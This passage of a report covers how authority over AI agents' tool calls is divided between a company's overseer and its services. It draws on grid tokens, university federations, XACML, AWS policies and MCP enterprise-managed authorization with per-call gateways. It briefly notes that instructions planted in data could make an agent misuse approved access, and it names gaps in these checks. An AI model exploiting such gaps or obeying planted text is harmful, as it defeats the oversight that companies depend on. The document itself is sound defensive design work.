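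According to Chadwick, the Globus team that built CAS never fully developed its support for detailed policies, and other systems overtook it. Chadwick helped build PERMIS, so he isn't a neutral judge. He reported in 2005 that a project in Glasgow was the first to pilot PERMIS with the Globus grid software.

### Twenty years of VOMS, then tokens

VOMS was in use the longest. Bockelman, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) report in *CMS Token Transition* that the LHC grid relied on identities and VOMS roles for nearly 20 years. CERN switched off its last VOMS administration services in June 2024, according to Dack, Agostini and colleagues (2025) in *WLCG transition from X.509 to Tokens*.

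The retirement happened mainly because few people outside physics had adopted this use of personal certificates, and because the old VOMS services depended on an operating system that was about to lose support. These reasons had little to do with who held authority, so the retirement is poor evidence against letting sites decide.

The replacement does move some authority from the site to the experiment, however. Under the old system, the site received an identity or role and decided whether to permit the operation. Now the experiment issues a token that authorises the operation, much as CAS did and as Blaze and colleagues had recommended. The site must still configure its machines to accept the experiment's tokens, but it makes fewer decisions about individual users.

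Central issuing has run into practical limits. CMS moved an average of 900,000 files a day in 2024, and each transfer takes seven tokens in its current software. Bockelman and colleagues estimated how many tokens this would require:

| Each token covers | Lifetime | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| One file | Not specified | More than 6 million |
| One dataset | One hour | 50,000 |
| One dataset | One week | 40,000 |

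Letting each token cover a whole dataset cuts the number of tokens by a factor of more than 100, but a stolen token then exposes more files.

In February 2024, the LHC experiments tested their systems with many millions of file transfers. Dack and colleagues report that requests to exchange and renew tokens overloaded some of the central token servers and file-transfer servers. Afterwards, the CMS experiment settled on tokens for whole datasets. ATLAS kept a separate token for each file but made it last several days to avoid renewals. ATLAS has also tested letting its data management system issue tokens itself, so that urgent work doesn't depend on the central server. The ALICE experiment has used a similar arrangement for 20 years.

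Companies that want a new token for each action an agent takes could face the same choice between broader tokens, longer-lived tokens and more issuers. Google's Zanzibar is centralised and fast, so the overload doesn't show that central systems must be slow. But most organisations have resources closer to CERN's than to Google's, and even CERN's experts had to compromise.

Shorter token lifetimes also require a more reliable issuer. Bockelman and colleagues calculate that CMS could tolerate a few days of outages a year with week-long tokens, but that one-hour tokens would require the token service to be available 99.7% of the time.

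The change has been slow. Work on the new tokens began in 2017, and by September 2025 they were used for roughly 50% of ATLAS's file-transfer traffic and 5% of CMS's, according to Litmaath's *Progress in the WLCG Transition to Tokens* (2025). GÉANT's *Token based authorisation* (2025) gives 2028 as the planned end of the old system. Many CMS tokens still grant broad permissions, which the experiment plans to narrow over several years.

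### University logins and missing facts

In university federations, a service can have the authority to decide access but lack the facts it needs to do so. Many federations use Shibboleth, software that lets people log in to outside services through their own university. When a researcher opens an outside data archive, the archive sends her browser to her university's login page. The university checks her password and returns a signed message, which may include attributes such as her name, email address or staff status. The archive then decides what she may do.

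The archive never receives her password and doesn't need to keep a list of every university's staff. But two organisations now control her access, because the archive decides which attributes it requires and the university decides which ones to release.

eduGAIN connects such federations around the world. GÉANT's *eduGAIN* dates its official launch to April 2011. At the end of 2025, it linked 83 federations with 6,202 identity providers (mostly universities and research institutions) and 3,906 services, according to GÉANT's *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator* (2026). So authority can stay distributed among thousands of organisations that share a common format and a set of basic rules.

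But GÉANT, which operates eduGAIN, also calls the release of attributes one of the biggest barriers for services. *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication* (2019) gives an example from a supercomputing site. Many institutions ignored the site's request for attributes and confirmed only that someone from the institution had logged in. The site couldn't match this anonymous person to an account, so the login was useless.

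InCommon (2018), the federation for American universities, attributes the institutions' restrictive practice to conservative readings of privacy law and to university IT departments that thought mainly about services under contract. *AARC* (2016), a draft design for research logins, adds that differences between national privacy laws and local policies slowed negotiations.

The federations' main remedy is a standard category for research services. A university can decide once to release a fixed set of attributes to every service in the category, instead of negotiating with each one. Most identity providers haven't adopted it. At the end of 2025, 2,125 of eduGAIN's identity providers (about 34%) supported the category. In 2019, the supercomputing site found that about a third of InCommon's did. These are different groups of institutions, so the figures don't show a trend.

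Internet2's *Ongoing Challenges of Attribute Release* (2022) reports that complaints about missing attributes had nearly disappeared from a meeting of research communities. The problem remained, but many groups now ran proxies to handle the missing information. Users of a decentralised system had built their own central components to fill a gap. Companies whose services disagree about what information an agent must supply may end up building gateways for the same reason.

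GÉANT's figures on security contacts show how much easier it is to coordinate a few organisations than many. In its annual communication checks, 81 of the 83 federations met the requirement for a security contact. Only 44.6% of the individual identity providers and services had one listed.

### XACML and rules that disagree

The eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) was an attempt to give all applications one language for their access rules. The standards body OASIS approved its first version in 2003. Applications keep their own enforcement points but can share one decision point. The policies at that decision point can come from different departments, so XACML needs a way to settle conflicts between them.

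Suppose one rule permits Alice's agent to read results for closed quarters, and another denies access to data on any company involved in a merger. The agent requests the third-quarter results of a company in merger talks, and both rules match. Under XACML 3.0, whether the agent gets the results depends on the combining algorithm the policy's author chose.

| Combining algorithm | Both rules match | Permit matches, but the merger status is missing | Neither rule matches |
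|---|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | Not applicable |
| Permit overrides | Permit | Permit | Not applicable |
| First applicable, with the permit rule first | Permit | Permit | Not applicable |
| Deny unless permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit unless deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |

"Deny unless permit" lets the agent read the figures during the merger, despite its strict-sounding name, because a single permit is enough. "Deny overrides" protects the figures. It also returns an error if the merger status is missing, and a cautious enforcement point would then refuse the call. Cedar doesn't offer this choice, because a matching forbid rule always overrides any permit.

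The combining algorithm also affects who has authority when two departments contribute rules to a central system. If finance writes the rule about mergers but the overseer's staff choose "permit overrides" for the policy that contains it, finance's refusal has no effect whenever another rule in that policy permits the request.

Published accounts of XACML's popularity seem to conflict. *On-line tracing of XACML-based policy coverage criteria* (2018) calls it the most commonly used standard for access policies, while Shen (2023), in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques*, writes that it "is not widely adopted". Neither gives a count of installations, but both could be right if most applications use their own formats and XACML is the most common of the few formal standards.

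The 2018 paper describes writing and managing real XACML policies as difficult and error-prone. Ramli (2015), in *Detecting Incompleteness, Conflicting and Unreachability XACML Policies using Answer Set Programming*, notes that administrators struggle to understand the overall effect of the policies they write. These are expert judgments unsupported by error rates.

Shen also blames the difficulty of scaling the required central authorization point and the work of rewriting applications to use XACML. Scaling is less of a problem than it sounds, because a company can run many copies of a decision point or build one into each application. Rewriting applications is a more serious problem for agents. A company can put a gateway in front of a vendor's finance service without changing the service, but it can't make the vendor replace the service's own access rules.

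Parts of XACML's design have lasted better than its policy language. For example, AuthZEN requests have the same four parts as XACML requests. OASIS published a draft of XACML 4.0 in February 2026 that includes a version in JSON, the lighter format that most web services now use.

### Ask the server or download the rules

Network engineers faced a related choice in the late 1990s. When a program requests reserved bandwidth for a video call, the router must check whether the user is entitled to it. The Internet Engineering Task Force's Common Open Policy Service (COPS), published in 2000, lets the router send each request to a central policy server and wait for a decision. A later extension lets the server send its rules to the router in advance, so that the router can apply them itself.

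Authority is central whether a router asks the server about each request or downloads its rules, because the same server supplies the policy. The trade-off resembles the one between deciding at each call and issuing a token in advance. Asking each time lets the server account for how much bandwidth other users have reserved, while downloaded rules still work if the connection fails. The COPS standard also allows a router to make local decisions, but the central server makes the final decision.

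The protocol for downloading rules didn't catch on. At a 2002 workshop on network management, operators said they had little experience with it and doubted that it met their needs. This is stronger evidence against that protocol than against downloaded rules in general. An overseer could send a finance gateway a rule such as "no agent may change bank details", and the gateway could apply it without calling a central server, but a limit on total spending would need a shared record of what had been spent.

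### Finding mistakes in permissions

An access rule that mistakenly grants too much can go unnoticed for a long time. Shen points out that the system keeps working normally and nobody complains, whereas someone who loses access usually reports it. In the 2019 Capital One breach, which affected more than 100 million people, the bank discovered the problem four months after the initial configuration error.

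Shen lists seven major incidents from 2016 to 2019, including the exposure of 154 million voter records and 24 million financial records. These incidents show how much damage one configuration error can do, but they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur in cloud accounts, because the list includes only publicly reported incidents and omits the number of accounts that had none.

People can also make mistakes before they write a rule. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on turning written requirements into access policies, describes "goal errors", in which an administrator misreads or lacks the information needed to tell whether a policy is right. Other administrators understand the goal but write a permission that conflicts with an existing restriction. A company secretary who assumes that "closed quarter" means the auditors have signed the accounts could make a goal error under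 either central or local authority.

Software can look for mistakes in three main ways:

- **Data mining** looks for unusual permissions. If 19 of the 20 people who use the ledger also use a certain folder, the software can ask whether the twentieth should have access too. One tool that Shen reviews, Bazz, also looks for people with more access than others in their group.
- **Verification** checks the rules against a formal statement, such as "nobody outside finance and the company secretary's staff can read unpublished results". It can find a violation before anybody makes the request, but someone has to write the statement correctly.
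- **Testing** sends sample requests to the policy and compares the answers with the expected ones. It misses any mistake that the samples don't cover.

Data mining takes the least human effort, but it assumes that most existing permissions are correct and produces both false alarms and misses. It may work less well for agents, because an agent that prepares one board packet every quarter, for example, has few similar agents to be compared with.

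Most of the verification and testing research in Shen's survey concerns policies written in XACML. A common rule language has a practical advantage, since one tool can check the finance, document and workflow policies together. When each service uses its own format, someone has to translate all three before software can find conflicts between them. But even a perfect check of the central rules would miss a permission that the finance service grants on its own.

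### What agents change

The programs run on earlier federations were fairly predictable. A physics job usually processes datasets that researchers chose before submitting it, so CMS can plan to give each workflow one token for the data it needs. The board-packet agent chooses its steps as it works, and it is hard to tell from a role such as "member of the company secretary's staff" which steps belong to the task.

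Permissions also update slowly compared with how fast an agent can act. CMS copies changes in group membership to its token server every three hours. That delay may be acceptable when a researcher leaves an experiment, but an agent that makes a call every ten seconds could make 1,080 calls before the next update.

In university federations, the attributes released at login describe the person logging in. They don't show which program is acting for her or what she asked it to do. Services for agents need those facts as well, but about two-thirds of eduGAIN's identity providers still don't support the standard release of much simpler attributes.

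Computing grids are a closer precedent because their jobs often run unattended. The CMS physics experiment is setting up a service that keeps long-lived credentials on a small number of protected servers and supplies jobs with fresh short-lived tokens. A company could use the same arrangement for an agent that works overnight. However, an agent can take new instructions from text planted in the data it reads, which physics software doesn't normally do.

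The division of work in VOMS and PERMIS should carry over more easily. The organisation that knows the user describes her role, and the one that owns the resource decides what the role allows. VOMS worked this way for nearly two decades across a large international grid. But the grid's members had joined to share their machines, and they worked together on common software. A company's finance, document and workflow vendors may have no such common purpose, so the success of VOMS is weaker evidence that they would agree on what an agent's role means.

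## How can authority be divided between the overseer and the services?

Under VOMS, the user's organisation described her role and each grid site decided what the role allowed. A company that runs agents usually wants more control. For example, it may want to stop agents from changing bank details anywhere, even where a service's own rules permit it.

The main way to divide authority is for the overseer to set an outer limit on what agents may do, while each service makes the final decision about its own resources. A tool call goes ahead only if both allow it.

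### A limit that grants nothing

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a working version of this design. A large customer may split its systems into many accounts, such as one each for finance, documents and workflow. Each account's administrators decide who may do what in it, and the customer's central team can attach a service control policy to all the accounts. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that such a policy limits the permissions that people and programs in an account can have, but never grants any. They can do only what both the central limits and the local rules allow, which the document calls the "logical intersection" of the two.

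Suppose the central team wants to prevent anyone from deleting archived ledgers. It could leave AWS's default policy in place, which allows everything, and add this one:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "s3:DeleteObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-corp-ledger-archive/*"
  }]
}
```

| Request in the finance account | Central limit | Finance's own rules | Result |
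|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent reads the third-quarter results | Allows | Allow | Goes ahead |
| Alice's agent reads payroll | Allows | Grant nothing | Refused |
| A finance administrator deletes an archived ledger | Forbids | Allow | Refused |

The finance administrators can't get around the limit by giving themselves full access. The central team could write this policy without knowing what "Q3 2026" means or which subsidiary is for sale. AWS's *Service control policy examples* describes these policies as "coarse-grained guardrails", and a central team can't accurately write much more than that for services it doesn't run.

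A service control policy doesn't apply to the management account, from which the central team runs the whole organisation, so an agent running there would have no outer limit. It also doesn't apply to the special roles that AWS's own services use, or to users from outside the organisation. If finance's rules let an outside auditor read a storage folder, the policy can't stop the auditor. AWS has a second type of central policy, the resource control policy, which sets limits on the resources themselves.

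A mistake by the central team can also affect every account at once. If the team removes the default policy without replacing it, every action in the other accounts fails. If it turns service control policies off and on again, only the default policy comes back, so the team's own limits don't apply until someone reattaches them.

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced separate identities for agents. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* notes that AWS hasn't yet explained how these will fit with existing roles and policies. Until AWS does, it is safest to assume that an agent can do whatever the role it runs under can do.

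### Who may connect to what

MCP's enterprise-managed authorization also splits authority between a central party and the service. The central party here is the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. The steps below follow Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*:

1. Alice logs in through the identity provider to the program that runs the agent. The program keeps a signed statement of who she is.
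2. The program sends that statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to the finance service.
3. The identity provider applies the company's rules, such as which groups may use finance's server. If they allow the connection, it issues a signed grant addressed to finance's authorization server.
4. The program presents the grant to that authorization server, which checks it, finds Alice's account and issues an access token.
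5. The agent calls the finance service with the token as often as it needs to, until the token expires.

Alice no longer has to approve finance, documents and workflow on three separate screens. She also can't connect a personal account to a work tool by accident, because she never chooses an account. The authorization server has to match her by a stable identifier in the grant or, for older accounts, by her email address. Matching by email needs some care, because a company may give a former employee's address to someone new.

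The grant is called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define its contents in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force:

| Field | Content for the board packet |
|---|---|
| iss | The company's identity provider |
| sub | Alice's identifier |
| aud | Finance's authorization server |
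| client_id | The agent's program, as that server knows it |
| jti, iat, exp | A unique number, the time of issue and the expiry time |
| resource, scope (optional) | The finance server and "financials.read" |
| authorization_details (optional) | A structured description, such as one company and one quarter |

The identity provider decides whether to issue the grant, but finance's authorization server still applies "its own local policy" to decide whether to accept it and which scopes to give. An outside vendor keeps the same control. Atlassian, whose MCP server supports the method in a private beta, checks the customer's grant and then issues its own limited token.

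Under enterprise-managed authorization, the identity provider therefore decides whether an agent can connect to a service, but not whether it can make a particular call. It takes no part in step 5, so it isn't consulted if Alice's agent uses its finance token to read the 2019 results or to make 500 reads in an hour. Even if the grant describes the permitted action in detail, the finance service still has to check each call against it.

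Chawla argues in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization Is a Foundation, Not a Ceiling* that this still allows planted instructions to make an agent misuse a connection the company has properly approved. Chawla's employer, Arcade, sells checks on individual actions, but Chawla describes the gap accurately. Okta, the first identity provider to support the method, has also moved toward checking agents' actions. *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026) reports that Okta now offers a gateway that makes decisions while agents are working.

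### Adding a check on every call

In November 2026, AWS published a two-part design that combines Okta's version of enterprise-managed authorization, called Cross App Access, with AgentCore, AWS's system for running agents. According to Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026), a machine-written French summary of the first part, Okta checks that the agent is active, that an administrator has assigned the user to it, and that an administrator has connected it to the relevant authorization server. Okta then issues a single-use grant that expires in five minutes. AgentCore exchanges the grant for an access token that also lasts five minutes and names both the user and the agent. The agent's own code never receives the service's credentials.

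AWS tested how quickly an administrator could cut off access. After the administrator removed a user's assignment to the agent, Okta refused new requests within about a second. Tokens it had already approved kept working until they expired, which took at most just under five minutes. The Model Context Protocol's documentation says that removal takes effect immediately, but this is true only of new grants.

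In the first part, each agent called each server directly. Le Fil IA's *Gouvernez l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026) gives AWS's reasons for changing this in the second part. Adding a tool required reconfiguring every agent that used it. Each agent's role could obtain credentials for every resource, and each server repeated the same group check in its own code, so the copies could become inconsistent.

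AWS therefore put a gateway in front of the servers. For the board packet, a finance query would pass three checks:

| Check | Question | When |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | May this agent act for Alice at this service? | When the program requests a grant |
| Gateway | Does a Cedar rule allow this agent to use this tool with the access Okta delegated? | Before every tool listing and every call |
| Finance's MCP server | Do Alice's groups and scope allow this request? | When the call arrives |

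The gateway makes its default-deny check before it exchanges the grant, so a refused call never produces a token for the finance service. The finance server then makes its own decision and records it.

The last check can be much finer than the gateway's. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reproduces another AWS design, in which the gateway decides whether a user's agent may run a query at all. The data service then removes the rows and columns that the user isn't allowed to see, so the gateway doesn't need a description of every table.

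Both are worked examples by a vendor, built on services that one company controls. They show that the layers can operate together, but AWS hasn't published figures for how many bad calls they stop.

### What two checks gain and cost

Some invented error rates show why a company might want both checks. Suppose the overseer wrongly allows 2% of forbidden calls and the service wrongly allows 3%. Suppose they also wrongly refuse 2% and 3% of proper calls. If their mistakes are independent:

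```
Forbidden calls that pass both = 0.02 × 0.03       = 0.06%
Proper calls that either refuses = 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 4.94%
```

Out of 100,000 forbidden calls, 60 would get through, compared with 2,000 if the overseer decided alone. But nearly one in twenty proper calls would be refused. A task with 30 calls would have a 78% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, up from 45% with the overseer alone. After a refusal, the agent can sometimes find another way to do the work, but sometimes Alice has to step in.

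The gain depends on the service making its own decision. If the finance service accepts any request that carries the gateway's credential, the share of forbidden calls that get through returns to 2%, and the company may believe it has two checks when it has one. Okta tells developers of MCP servers, "Never rely on upstream validation alone".

Two real checks can also fail together when they rely on the same facts. In the AWS design, Okta, the gateway and the finance server all depend on Okta's records about Alice. If those records still list her in the company secretary's office after she has moved, all three checks may pass. Suppose such mistakes cause the overseer and the service to both allow the same 1% of forbidden calls, while their overall error rates stay at 2% and 3%. Then about 1.02% of forbidden calls get through, 17 times as many as with independent errors.

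A broader outer limit lets more forbidden calls through but blocks fewer proper ones. Suppose the overseer enforces only a few simple rules, and so misses 40% of forbidden calls but wrongly refuses only 0.1% of proper ones.

| Arrangement | Forbidden calls allowed | Proper calls refused |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 2% | 2% |
| Service alone | 3% | 3% |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.06% | 4.94% |
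| Both, with 1% of forbidden calls fooling both | 1.02% | 4.94% |
| Service trusts the gateway | 2% | 2% |
| Broad outer limit and a service that decides | 1.2% | 3.1% |

With the broad limit, the company still stops more than half of the forbidden calls that the service would have missed, and it blocks almost no extra work. This seems a sensible starting point for most services. For actions such as payments, where one mistake can do far more harm than a few wrongful refusals, the stricter combination is probably worthwhile.

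### Which rule belongs where

For the board packet, the overseer should hold the rules that span services or apply to every agent, and the services should hold those that depend on what their data means.

| Rule | Who writes it | Where the check happens |
|---|---|---|
| Only the company secretary's staff may connect this agent to finance | The company's identity team | Identity provider |
| No agent may change bank details or delete archives | The overseer's staff | Gateway |
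| Nothing goes to the committee until Alice has seen the draft | Alice, in her request | Overseer's record of the task, before any notice |
| Agents may read only closed quarters, and nothing about a company in merger talks | Finance | Finance service, as it releases the figures |
| Only committee members may open the packet | The company secretary's staff | Document service |
| A reviewer must still be on the committee | The company secretary's staff | Workflow service, as it sends the notice |

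Alice's own limit is the hardest to enforce, because the agent needs to notify the reviewers eventually. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes a way to enforce such a limit without relying on the agent. The agent can only propose an email. After a person approves it, a separate program gets a token based on that person's login and sends the message. The mail server can then identify who approved the message, and the agent never holds a token that could send mail. A workflow service could send the board-packet notices in the same way.

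Stevens uses more than one method for the four servers in the example. The document server receives the employee's identity, so the agent can find only what the employee could read. Google's BigQuery database receives the agent's own identity, because the agent reads a fixed set of tables and enforcing each employee's limits there would take a lot of extra work. Using the agent's identity would be a poor choice for finance if Alice and her colleagues have access to different figures.

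The overseer can also tighten its limit as the task proceeds. Silverlock calls this a "Trust Ratchet" in *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper from the network company Cloudflare. At the start, the agent may do only what the approved template for the task, the user's permissions, the agent's own permissions, and the resource owner's policy all allow. Certain events then remove permissions for the rest of the task. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers. Once the agent has read protected data, it can no longer contact the processor or the vendor's support desk, but it can still post its summary to the finance team's channel.

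In the same way, the board-packet agent could lose access to outside charting sites before it receives unpublished results. To ensure this order, the program around the agent holds the finance service's response until every enforcement point confirms the new limit, and blocks the response if any confirmation is missing. No single service could enforce this rule, because the finance service doesn't control access to the charting sites, and those sites have no record of what the agent has read.

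### When the two disagree

A refusal from either side takes effect automatically. If the gateway allows the third-quarter query and finance refuses it because of a merger, the agent doesn't get the results. A refusal that somebody thinks is wrong is harder to handle.

In the simplest arrangement, only the people who own a rule can lift a refusal based on it. If a call is refused because finance forgot to mark the quarter as closed, finance has to correct the ledger, and the overseer's staff can't approve the call themselves. If a gateway rule blocks a notice to a new committee member who uses an outside address, finance can't approve an exception. When the two teams can't agree, the company needs a named person above both to decide, such as the chief financial officer for unpublished results. The call should stay blocked until that person decides.

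Alice can only go to the right team if she knows which check refused the call. Chawla suggests giving the agent a short reason code and keeping the detailed rules in internal logs. A code such as "finance: period not open to agents" would be enough for Alice to ask finance, and it wouldn't disclose the merger.

Repeated disagreements can show that a rule is badly written. Silverlock proposes reviewing refusals that regularly coincide with failed work and sending the evidence to the rule's owner. Any change would apply only to future tasks. The number of refusals alone isn't good evidence, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

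### Outages and delay

Requiring two approvals also means two systems have to be working. If the overseer and the finance service's decision point are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, each is down for about 8.8 hours a year, and the agent can't query finance for about 17.5 hours.

Silverlock's rule is that the shared control system "must fail closed", meaning that agents stop when it is unavailable. This is the right default for the board packet, because otherwise an attacker could remove the outer limit by switching off the overseer. But some work can continue during an outage. The broad rules change rarely, so the gateway can keep a signed copy and apply it for a while. It can't do the same for Alice's spending limit or her approval of the draft, because these depend on the current state of the task.

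Finance's decision shouldn't have a fallback. A stored copy could miss the merger, and a decision point that runs beside the ledger will often go down with it anyway. If the ledger and document services are working during an outage, Alice can still open them herself, so a late packet is an inconvenience that doesn't justify letting the agent go unchecked.

An outage at the identity provider takes effect more slowly. With five-minute tokens, the agent would lose access to all three services within five minutes. Longer-lived tokens would let it keep working through a short outage but would delay any withdrawal of access. The CMS physicists faced a similar trade-off.

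The delay is less of a concern. In AWS's test, the Okta steps added about 0.6 seconds to a request that took about 30 seconds. A two-hour task at three services would need 72 tokens if each lasted five minutes. If each token took 0.6 seconds to obtain, they would add 43 seconds. Checks on single calls are faster. Chawla cites Microsoft's own benchmark for a simple rule engine, in which 99% of checks took less than 0.1 milliseconds. He puts typical local checks with another engine at under 10 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds each, two checks on each of 30 calls would add 0.6 seconds. Waiting for a manager's approval can take hours, so a company that wants faster agents should start by reducing those waits.

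### Three situations

How much of this design a company can use depends on who owns the services.

| | One company's own services | One company, many outside services | Agents crossing company boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the user | The company | The company, where the vendor accepts its grants | Each company, for its own people |
| Who sets the outer limit | The overseer, at a gateway and in the cloud accounts | The overseer, at the identity provider and a gateway | Each company, for its own agents only |
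| Who decides about the data | The department that owns it | The vendor's service, using the customer's settings | The company that owns it |
| Main weakness | Services may simply trust the gateway | Vendors' support is uneven | Nobody can follow the whole task |

A company that runs its own finance, document and workflow services can require all of them to accept the same kind of token and make their own checks. It can also block calls that bypass the gateway. The full AWS design is realistic for such a company if someone regularly sends a forbidden request directly to each service to confirm that the service refuses it.

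With outside services, the company depends on the vendors. According to Model Context Protocol, enterprise-managed authorization only helps if the identity provider, the agent's program and the service's authorization server all work together. When this extension became stable in June 2026, Model Context Protocol listed Okta as the only supported identity provider and seven companies with compatible servers, including Asana, Figma and Linear. Keycloak, an open-source alternative to Okta, has experimental support for accepting the extension's grants, but Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* says that Keycloak's developers advise against using this in production.

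More vendors will probably add support, because large customers will ask for it. WorkOS, which sells login software to such vendors, notes that Okta now includes the feature in its core plans and has more than 20,000 customers. For services that don't support it, employees still have to approve access one by one, as they do for the outside ticketing system in Stevens's example.

When an agent works across companies, no overseer has authority over both sides. Suppose a committee member works for an outside audit firm, and the firm's agent fetches the board packet. The firm can stop its agent from opening certain kinds of file or uploading them elsewhere. The company's outer limit covers only its own agents, so the document service's check is the only one the company can rely on. In a similar case, where two customers call an agent in a provider's account, AWS evaluates both the provider's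 rules for the agent and the rules on the caller's side.

The firm's identity provider could issue an ID-JAG for the packet, but only if the document service's authorization server already trusts that provider for logins. This is manageable for one audit firm, but with hundreds of partners, the company would face the same missing facts and uneven support that the university federations did.

### Who should have the last word?

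Supporters of central identity argue that a company can't protect itself if every employee decides which tools to connect. Model Context Protocol calls the identity provider the "authoritative decision-maker" for access to MCP servers. The provider can apply the same rule to everyone, keep one record of who connected to what, and cut off a departing employee in one place. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* focuses mainly on the risk from agents that teams set up without registering them, whose tokens don't identify a responsible person. Okta has a commercial interest because it sells the central system, but the surveys of shared keys and untracked servers suggest that the problem is common.

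The case for letting services make the final decision is that they know what their data means and receive calls that never went through the company's systems. An outside vendor also has to protect its customers from one another, so it can't let one customer's identity provider decide what its servers release. The draft lets the service's authorization server refuse any grant, even though Parecki works for Okta, which sells identity provider software.

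Most of the arguments for central identity concern who may connect, while most of the arguments for services concern what happens afterwards, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. A service should always be able to refuse, but it shouldn't be able to admit an agent the company has rejected. Enterprise-managed authorization enforces that restriction only if the server declares that clients must use the company's route. If finance leaves the ordinary consent screen open, Alice can still approve her agent herself after the identity provider has refused it.
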